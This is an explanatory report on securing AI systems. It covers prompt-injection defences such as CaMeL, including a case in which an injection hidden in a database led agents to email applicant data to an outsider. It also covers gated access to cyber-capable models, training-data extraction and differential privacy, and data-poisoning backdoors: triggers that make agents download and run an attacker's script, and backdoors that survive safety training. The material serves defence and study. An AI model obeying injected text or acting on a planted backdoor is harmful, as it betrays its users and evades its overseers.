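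Some requests require the planning model to use information from untrusted text. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting proposed in her email, the planning model's next step depends on whether the email proposes one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which is too little to carry an injected instruction. A one-word answer can still do damage when the question is important enough. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a source is asked whether a confidential draft has approval for release, and a false yes would lead to its release.

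CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), uses the same separation, but its planning model writes a complete Python program for the task before it receives any untrusted data. Text in an email may determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new step. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, CaMeL also tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags before each use of a tool.

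This protection can fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A coordinating agent got the applicants' details from a database agent and put a summary into its instructions to a notification agent. The summary included an injection that had been hidden in the database. The notification agent treated the instructions as a trusted request from its user, so it also emailed the details to an outsider.

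Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this weakness by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The small difference between the last two figures understates the problem, because an attacker who knows about the weakness can target it, as the researchers did in their demonstration.

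### The loss of useful work

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. Costa's group used its 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals to compare FIDES with an ordinary agent, both running GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed without attacks, and the number of injections that succeeded in separate tests with attacks.

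| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks on both agents. Under those checks, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent. The unprotected agent completed 84%, so a company that adopted FIDES with this model would lose about two-fifths of the work its agent could do. Costa's group call the loss modest, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

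Some of the loss comes from mistakes by the planning model, such as confusing variable names. GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, and better models should make fewer of these mistakes. Peters-Gill's group tested five models and found that the loss from their extended version of CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable. The rest of the loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policy blocks this since the labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

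The zeros in the table also need qualifying, because Costa's group excluded both attacks that only changed the text of a message and actions that the policy allowed. They also labelled as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A company has no such list and must decide for itself which data an attacker could reach.

Ma's group ran a harder test of ten defences, using attacks that adapt to each one. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy without tracking where all the data came from, reduced task completion by at most 7 points. With GPT-4o-mini, 7.7% of the adaptive attacks got past it. ROPE, an information-flow system from some of the same researchers, lowered task completion about as little as Progent, which suggests that strong protection need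 not always reduce it as much as CaMeL does. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than filters and similar light defences, because its planning model has to write long programs.

### Who writes the rules

Information-flow control depends on the quality of its labels and policies, which someone has to write. In CaMeL, a policy is Python code that receives a proposed action with the tags on its data and returns "allow" or "deny". A company with dozens of tools needs rules for each consequential action. Peters-Gill's group ran CaMeL without policies, partly because their results would otherwise have depended on arbitrary choices among many possible rules.

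The rules also need maintenance. If an update makes a document converter send files to an outside server, an old policy may keep approving the converter because its name and inputs haven't changed. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with a description of what data it can read, where it can send data and what it can change. An incomplete description would still let attacks through. Several systems use a language model to write policies from the user's request or company documents, which saves labour, but the model's errors can become rules. Buyers will also find these systems hard to compare. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, attribute this to the lack of shared formal definitions, which they try to supply.

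Restrictive labels also tend to spread, a problem known as label creep. If an agent reads one confidential file, everything it writes afterwards may count as confidential, as may everything other agents write after reading its output. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using thousands of abstract tasks and no language model. Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because messages didn't pass through intermediaries, which would have picked up the labels too. Adding agents also reduced the spread, but it creates more connections to monitor. Five agents that can all contact each other have 10 connections, while twenty have 190.

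Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread, but no arrangement eliminated it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a way to remove labels safely, for instance when a summary no longer contains anything confidential. An organisation can ask a person to approve each exception, but people who see many requests may start approving them without reading them.

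### Restricting access to cyber-capable models

AI developers also use access control to limit who can use their models' most dangerous abilities. A model that finds security flaws can help a software company fix its product or help a criminal break into it, and both may word the request the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone asking a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". Refusing such requests to stop attackers would also obstruct defenders.

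OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, bases access on evidence about the person making the request. Individuals can verify their identity through an automated process, after which the model's safeguards interfere less with their security work. Teams that need more permissive models can apply to an invitation-only programme. Verified users must still follow OpenAI's rules, which prohibit stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without authorisation.

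In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can help specialists analyse compiled software for flaws without its source code. OpenAI gave access to the US and UK government institutes that test AI models so that they could evaluate it. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, its restricted release of the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing also control who can use such abilities.

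Verified access is attractive because it gives the developer information that the request lacks. A bank's security team has a known employer and a reason to examine the bank's software, and the developer can hold the team accountable for misuse. OpenAI also expects models with similar abilities to become widely available, including some with published weights, whose developers cannot check who uses them. Giving defenders early access lets them find and fix flaws before that happens. A criminal can still steal a verified user's login, so the developer has to keep monitoring what verified users do.

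The main objection is that the defenders with the least help may also find it hardest to qualify. A large bank can assign staff to an application and point to a long record of security work. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software, or the only technician at a small hospital, may have neither the time nor the record. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and the participants it names include US Bank and Zscaler, a large security company. It also warns that customers may face limits if they reach its models through another company's platform or don't let OpenAI retain their data. A hospital could have good privacy reasons for not allowing that retention. A refusal at the wrong moment can hamper defenders, as Hugging Face's staff found in July 2026 when hosted models rejected requests they made while investigating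 an intrusion.

OpenAI says that it wants to serve legitimate defenders "large and small" and that it shouldn't decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Its automated identity check helps with this because an individual can pass it without an institution's backing. The company has also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work and provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. These measures give small defenders access to the basic tier and some finished services, but not to the most capable models, which still require vetting.

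## Keeping training data private

Encryption and access control protect the files that hold training data, but a model trained on those files memorises some of the text and can reveal it to anyone with an account. Developers can clean the data before training, limit how much the model learns from any one record, or try to remove a record from the trained model. Differential privacy limits what the model learns from each record with a mathematical guarantee, but it has so far greatly reduced the quality of language models.

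### How researchers measure memorisation

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model has memorised a passage if training on it made that probability unusually high. To test for extraction, researchers usually take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

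*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) recounts the early work on extracting training data from language models. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues had a model generate a large amount of text and used membership inference to pick out likely training passages. They recovered hundreds of verbatim sequences, some rare or sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Carlini's group later found that memorisation increases with model size, prompt length, and the number of times a passage appears in the training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from various models, including ChatGPT, whose safeguards they got around.

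In 2025, safeguards on commercial models still didn't reliably stop them from reproducing training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. GPT-4.1 produced only 4.0% before it refused to continue. The researchers had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1, but not Gemini or Grok. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them, and most of the group's experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Famous books are also widely quoted and copied online, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce a medical record it saw once.

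A match doesn't prove memorisation, because a good model can guess a predictable ending. To measure this effect, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran the same test on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it, which the model could not have memorised. With 10-token endings, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could be good guessing. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the new passages turned out to be text from the training data.

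To judge a single passage, Cooper's group compare its probability with those of N similar passages that the model never saw:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages with at least as high a probability) / (N + 1).

A test that calls a passage memorised only when p is at most 0.01 will wrongly flag an unseen passage at most 1% of the time, provided the comparison passages are similar to the one being tested. Newer Wikipedia articles, for example, may be harder to predict simply because they cover newer subjects.

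Much of what a model memorises is also very hard to extract. If each attempt produces a passage with probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Cooper's group found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later novel by the same author for comparison. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. Some of the remaining memorised text was so unlikely to appear that an attacker sending a thousand queries a second would need several times the age of the universe to extract it. The 12.3% figure better indicates what a customer could extract through an interface. Someone who holds the weights can calculate the probability of a suspected passage without waiting for the model to produce it.

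These choices help explain why estimates vary so much. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences.

### How well membership inference works

In a strong membership inference attack, the attacker trains many "reference models", some with the record in question and some without it. The attacker measures the models' typical error on the record in each group, then checks which group the target model's error resembles.

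Researchers often summarise the result as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Because an average can hide a few very exposed records, researchers also report how many training records the attack identifies when it wrongly flags only a small share of outside records, such as 1%.

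Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Under ordinary training conditions, the membership inference attack's AUC stayed below 0.7, and larger models were not consistently more or less exposed. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. A company that trains repeatedly on a small set of customer records should therefore expect more exposure than the results under ordinary conditions suggest.

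Some earlier papers reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they took their non-training records from after the model's training cutoff, so the attacks may only have been telling old text from new. *CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids this by comparing passages a model had processed by a certain point in training with passages it processed later. The one attack that clearly beat guessing on a 70-million-parameter model lost much of its advantage on larger ones. In *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which also covers later stages of training, the best attack reached an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematical data was much easier to detect than anything else.

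Membership inference is a weak attack on most large language models, at least for a typical record. Training data may still be vulnerable to extraction, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well the two attacks worked.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits both attacks by making the trained model depend very little on any one record. The training procedure has to be partly random, so that the same data can lead to many different models. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the training procedure. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

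Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε is small, training is almost equally likely to produce any given model with or without a patient's record. An attacker who examines the finished model can therefore learn little about whether the record was used.

The parameter δ allows small exceptions to the e^ε limit. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With a million records and δ = 0.001, that procedure would publish about a thousand of them. A common rule is therefore to keep δ well below one divided by the number of records.

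*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the privacy guarantee holds whatever an attacker later does with the model. Querying the model a million times, retraining it or reading its weights can't weaken the guarantee unless the attacker gets the original data from somewhere else.

By Bayes' rule, an attacker's odds that a record was in the training data, after seeing the model, are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio of probabilities. When δ = 0, differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore become at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certain, which is 88% for ε = 2 and 52.5% for ε = 0.1. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach only about 7% at ε = 2.

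The guarantee weakens quickly when the same information is in several records. If five records mention a patient's diagnosis, removing them one at a time means applying the inequality five times, so the ratio can reach e^(5ε). If ε is 2 for one record, it is effectively 10 for the diagnosis. At that level the bound rules out almost nothing, though the model won't necessarily reveal the diagnosis.

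### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. The usual private version, called DP-SGD, changes each step as follows:

1. The program picks a batch at random and calculates a separate gradient g for each example.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
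3. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. It adds random Gaussian noise to every number in the sum, with a standard deviation of σC.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and uses it to update the weights.
6. It records how much privacy the step has cost.

Clipping stops even a very unusual record from changing the sum by more than C. The noise then hides a change of that size. Larger values of σ give more privacy but make learning harder.

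Each step reveals a little about the data, so the privacy loss accumulates. The simplest rule adds up the ε of every step, but over thousands of steps the total would be too large to be useful. Better methods give a smaller total by accounting for the random batches, since most steps don't involve a given record, and for the fact that the worst case is unlikely to occur at every step.

Noise does less damage in a large batch because it is spread over more examples. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) concludes that developers training privately should use a much smaller model and much larger batches than they otherwise would. Private training therefore takes a lot of compute for the quality it delivers.

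### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a language model with 1 billion parameters whose weights Google released in September 2025. Google trained it with differential privacy from the start, at ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, according to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025). At its release, it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start, and no larger one appears to have come out by October 2026.

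The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or document. Google splits long documents into several sequences and sometimes packs short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate sequence. By the calculation above, text in seven sequences has an effective ε of 14. Someone whose address is on fifty web pages gets essentially no protection from the guarantee. Sinha and McKenna say it would be better to protect all of a user's data together where developers can tell which data belongs to whom.

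The δ is also less strict than it looks. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens would fill about 13 billion sequences, so a procedure that published each sequence with probability δ would reveal one or two on average. DP-SGD doesn't publish sequences outright, and its exceptions to the ε limit are usually much milder.

Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation with about a million training samples, giving it 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. The test found no exact matches and no approximate ones, which could differ in up to 10% of the text. Every Gemma model in the comparison that Google had trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation. Sinha and McKenna say informally that VaultGemma essentially does not know a fact found in only one sequence. The privacy bound by itself doesn't establish that, since ε = 2 allows an attacker to become 88%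 certain that a sequence was in the training data. The memorisation test is better evidence, though only about verbatim or nearly verbatim text.

The loss of quality was large. The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in per cent, with those of Gemma 3 1B (a similar model trained without differential privacy) and GPT-2 (from 2019).

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
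| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Its largest relative drop from Gemma 3 is on TriviaQA. This makes sense because many trivia answers appear in only a few documents, and differential privacy applies equally to rare facts about history and rare facts about patients.

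Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models often invent false claims in place of facts they didn't learn. They had models write encyclopaedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of claims by the private model VaultGemma were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on the same data as VaultGemma, got 50.3%, but it is about twice the size, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

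The same researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts to measure how often a fact had to appear for the model to learn it. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, facts had to appear 60 times per pass, and with ε = 13 or less, the model learned none of them even at that rate. These thresholds don't apply directly to large training runs, since VaultGemma can answer some trivia questions with ε = 2. But they show that a model can fail to learn facts it encounters hundreds of times.

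### Private fine-tuning

Many organisations don't need to train a model from scratch. A hospital can use differential privacy to train an existing model further on its patients' notes, which is called fine-tuning. This works with much larger models than VaultGemma. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports training models of up to 32 billion parameters at ε = 0.5, with little extra training time. The method keeps private people's choices between alternative answers, which developers use to improve a model's replies. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a model that completes programmers' code.

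Fine-tuning can also preserve more of the model's accuracy. When Ramesh's group fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on new articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct without privacy protection and 33.8% with ε = 16. That is a smaller loss than VaultGemma's, but ε = 16 is a very weak privacy guarantee.

Private fine-tuning protects only the records the organisation adds. If the original model memorised someone's phone number, it remains in the fine-tuned model. Google's VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. Sinha's talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026), on fine-tuning with the software behind VaultGemma, defines the goal as protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction. That may be enough for a hospital mainly concerned with protecting its own patients' notes.

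### Removing duplicates and personal details

Deduplication removes repeated passages before training. It takes little computation compared with private training and should reduce memorisation, since repetition is one of its main causes. It also makes differential privacy more useful, because the guarantee holds in full for a fact in one record but is very weak for a fact in five. But a program that looks for identical text will miss a phone number repeated on five otherwise different web pages. Deduplication also gives no guarantee for a passage that appears only once.

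Developers can also search for personal details and delete or replace them. Names, email addresses and card numbers often follow patterns that software can recognise. Google filtered some personal information out of VaultGemma's data in addition to using differential privacy. Pattern-matching software may miss a phone number written out in words, and removing names often isn't enough to hide who someone is. If a note describes a 43-year-old small-town teacher with a rare disease, her neighbours may recognise her even without her name. Ramesh and colleagues cite several studies to argue that simple anonymisation offers too little protection.

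Both measures are still worth taking because they reduce the number of secrets a model can memorise, and an organisation can combine them with differential privacy.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, the data stays where it is. A phone maker that wants to improve its keyboard sends the current model to many phones, each phone trains it on the owner's messages, and only the resulting changes to the weights go back to a central server. The server averages these updates and sends out a new model. This avoids collecting everyone's messages in one place, where a single breach could expose them all.

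However, the updates can reveal the messages. For example, part of a model might multiply two inputs, x₁ and x₂, by weights and add another adjustable number, called a bias. If the error signal at its output is g, the gradients for the weights are gx₁ and gx₂, and the gradient for the bias is g. If a phone sends the gradients 6, 10 and 2, dividing the first two by the third gives 3 and 5, the phone's original inputs. Averaging over many messages makes the inputs harder to recover, but researchers have reconstructed images and text from small batches by searching for inputs that would produce the same update.

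Secure aggregation makes such reconstruction harder. Each phone adds random numbers to its update that cancel out when the server sums all the updates, so the server can recover only the total. The total may still reveal something about an unusual user, and the finished model can still memorise messages. Developers therefore often also add clipping and noise, this time treating all of one user's data as a single record.

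Users normally have to trust the company to add that noise. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system whose privacy guarantees outsiders can verify. It moves computation from people's devices to servers with trusted execution environments, which Google says makes training faster and more accurate and lets more devices take part. The change also makes users' privacy depend on the security of that hardware, which researchers with physical access have broken in other systems.

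### Machine unlearning

Sometimes a developer needs to remove a record after training, for example because a patient withdraws consent. Machine unlearning is the attempt to produce the model that would have resulted without that record. The reliable method is to delete the record and retrain from scratch, which can be extremely expensive for a large model. A developer can reduce the cost by training several smaller models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers. Only the model trained on the deleted record then needs retraining, but the combination may be less accurate than one model trained on all the data.

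Most methods for large language models instead adjust the existing weights, for instance by training the model to give the unwanted text a low probability while preserving its other abilities. The model may then stop repeating the text but still retain the underlying information. Researchers have recovered supposedly removed knowledge by briefly training such models on related material, and in some cases just by storing the weights at lower precision.

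This makes unlearning hard to verify. A developer can ask the model for a deleted phone number in a hundred ways and get nothing, but the next prompt might still reveal it. More generally, Cooper and colleagues point out that failing to extract a passage in a memorisation test is not evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. Differential privacy avoids some of this difficulty because a model trained with a small ε is already close to one that was never trained on the record.

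Unlearning also can't change copies of the model outside the developer's control. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who downloaded the earlier version can keep using it, even though it was trained on the patient's record.

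## Keeping training data free of tampering

Privacy measures limit what a model reveals about its training data, but they do little to stop someone from changing what it learns. Differential privacy limits the influence of a single record, but if an attacker plants 250 records, ε is multiplied by 250 and the guarantee is no longer useful. Developers need other defences against data poisoning, which they can apply when collecting data, when filtering it, during training, and after the model is finished.

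A malicious dataset can also run code on the computer that opens it, as happened on a Hugging Face server in July 2026. This is an attack on infrastructure rather than data poisoning. The main protections are malware scanners and ordinary software security, which don't help against a poisoned document because it contains only text.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small, fixed number of documents can be enough to poison a model. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, and larger models would need more.

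The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The amount of clean data grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

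The group measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

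Gibberish output is easy to plant and does limited harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviour such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. The pretraining experiments also didn't test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, say the result suggests that a few samples can poison language models of any size, but the experiment only tested models with up to 13 billion parameters.

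A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), planted a more dangerous backdoor. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When a trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which an employee of that company might type in an ordinary request.

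The table shows the share of test prompts for which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | File path with company name | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Measuring the attack over 32 attempts makes it look stronger than measuring a single attempt would, but an attacker whose backdoor reaches many users gets many chances. Without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on ordinary benchmarks matched those of clean models.

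This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, roughly as much text as the 250 longer documents in the earlier study. The 4-billion-parameter agent then produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave a lower rate, 0.8%, so neither number is precise. Nobody has yet shown that 250 documents can reliably plant a harmful action in an agent.

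### Provenance and signatures

Provenance is a record of where data came from and who has changed it. A publisher can make later changes detectable by signing a hash of each file with a private key. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file does. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file is the one the publisher signed.

Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Carlini's group showed that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and put new material there. If the list includes a hash of each original file, developers can use it to detect and reject the replacements.

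A signature can't show that the data was clean when the publisher signed it. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's group also examined edits to Wikipedia and estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its tokens. If someone signs a copy of Wikipedia that contains such edits, every later signature check will succeed and the poisoned text will remain. Banerjee and Aarne describe how, in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, which then let users bypass the model's safeguards. A valid signature on those repositories would have shown only that the text came from him.

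In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. They recommend choosing reliable sources, tracking provenance, verifying data with hashes and digital signatures, and restricting who can change it. A hospital that gets its data from a few known suppliers can follow this advice fairly easily, but it is much harder to apply to text from millions of websites, most of which don't digitally sign their content.

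### Filtering

Developers already filter web text heavily to improve its quality, and this removes a lot of planted text by accident. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would survive if an attacker posted comments on public web pages. They put question-and-answer texts into saved copies of pages, in place of real comments, and ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The estimated chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is

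0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

The first number is the share of pages with a comment section, the second is the share of planted comments that remain after software extracts the page's text, and the third is the share of those pages that pass the filters. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most have no comment section, so the attacker would post around 6,500 comments, which is feasible with automated tools.

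This calculation combines two experiments that aren't closely comparable. The planted comments averaged about 38 words, whereas the poisoned documents in the gibberish study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not be enough to plant a backdoor. The researchers also posted nothing on live websites, where protections against bots would block some attempts. Other developers may use stricter filters than Dolma 3's.

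The filters removed pages for reasons that had little to do with poison. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted comments, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. A filter designed to find poison could look for statistically unusual text. That should work well against long runs of random tokens, but it would miss poison that reads like ordinary writing.

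The agent experiment suggests that poisoned documents can also be more effective when they resemble ordinary writing. Hu's group compared two kinds of document. One imitated a conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. The other looked like a manual page, forum answer or change log, and stated as fact that the trigger leads to the command. With the file-path trigger, the largest agent produced the command for 92.7% of prompts after training on the second kind and 3.2% after training on the first.

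Hu and colleagues argue that such documents give filters little to detect. But all of them directed the agent to the same web address, so a search for unusual commands repeated across unrelated documents might find them. An attacker could vary the command, though this might make the association harder for the model to learn.

A filter also has to catch nearly all of the poisoned documents. If 250 are enough and an attacker plants 25,000, a filter that catches 99% will still let the attack succeed. False positives do less harm here than in a security alarm, because nobody has to investigate them and a developer with a billion documents can discard ten million harmless ones. The main danger is that the filter discards most of what was written about some rare subject or in a small language.

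Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. The researchers suggest filtering user comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to see what strangers have added. These measures rely on where text came from rather than on recognising malicious text, but they would also reduce the influence of honest contributors to open forums, which can be a valuable source of technical knowledge.

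### Clean training after the poison

In some experiments, further training on clean data reduced the effect of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues, for example, planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened it.

Graf and colleagues tested poisoned training data that made models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference for the attacker's chosen company by 19.0 percentage points. Later training on clean conversations cut this increase to 2.6 points. It removed less of the effect in the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, where the increase fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

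Hu's group, by contrast, found that their file-path backdoor survived clean training. It was at 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last, and it was strongest in the largest model. One likely reason is that the clean training taught the agents how to use tools but never contradicted what they had learned about the trigger. Hu's group also used hundreds of thousands of different poisoned documents, while Graf's group repeated 40 short texts for each pair of companies. Varied examples may teach a model a more general rule, which later training is less likely to overwrite.

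Safety training can also fail to remove backdoors. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and then applied several standard safety training methods, none of which removed them. Adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train against it, made the backdoors harder to detect. Developers therefore can't assume that a model has no backdoors just because its later training was free of tampering.

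### Scanning a finished model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that looks for backdoors in a finished model. It makes use of memorisation, which is a privacy problem but can help here, because backdoored models often memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
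2. It searches these outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It adds each candidate string to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

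The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, since part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence and five of six that made a model write insecure code.

None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms on a site that hosts 100,000 models.

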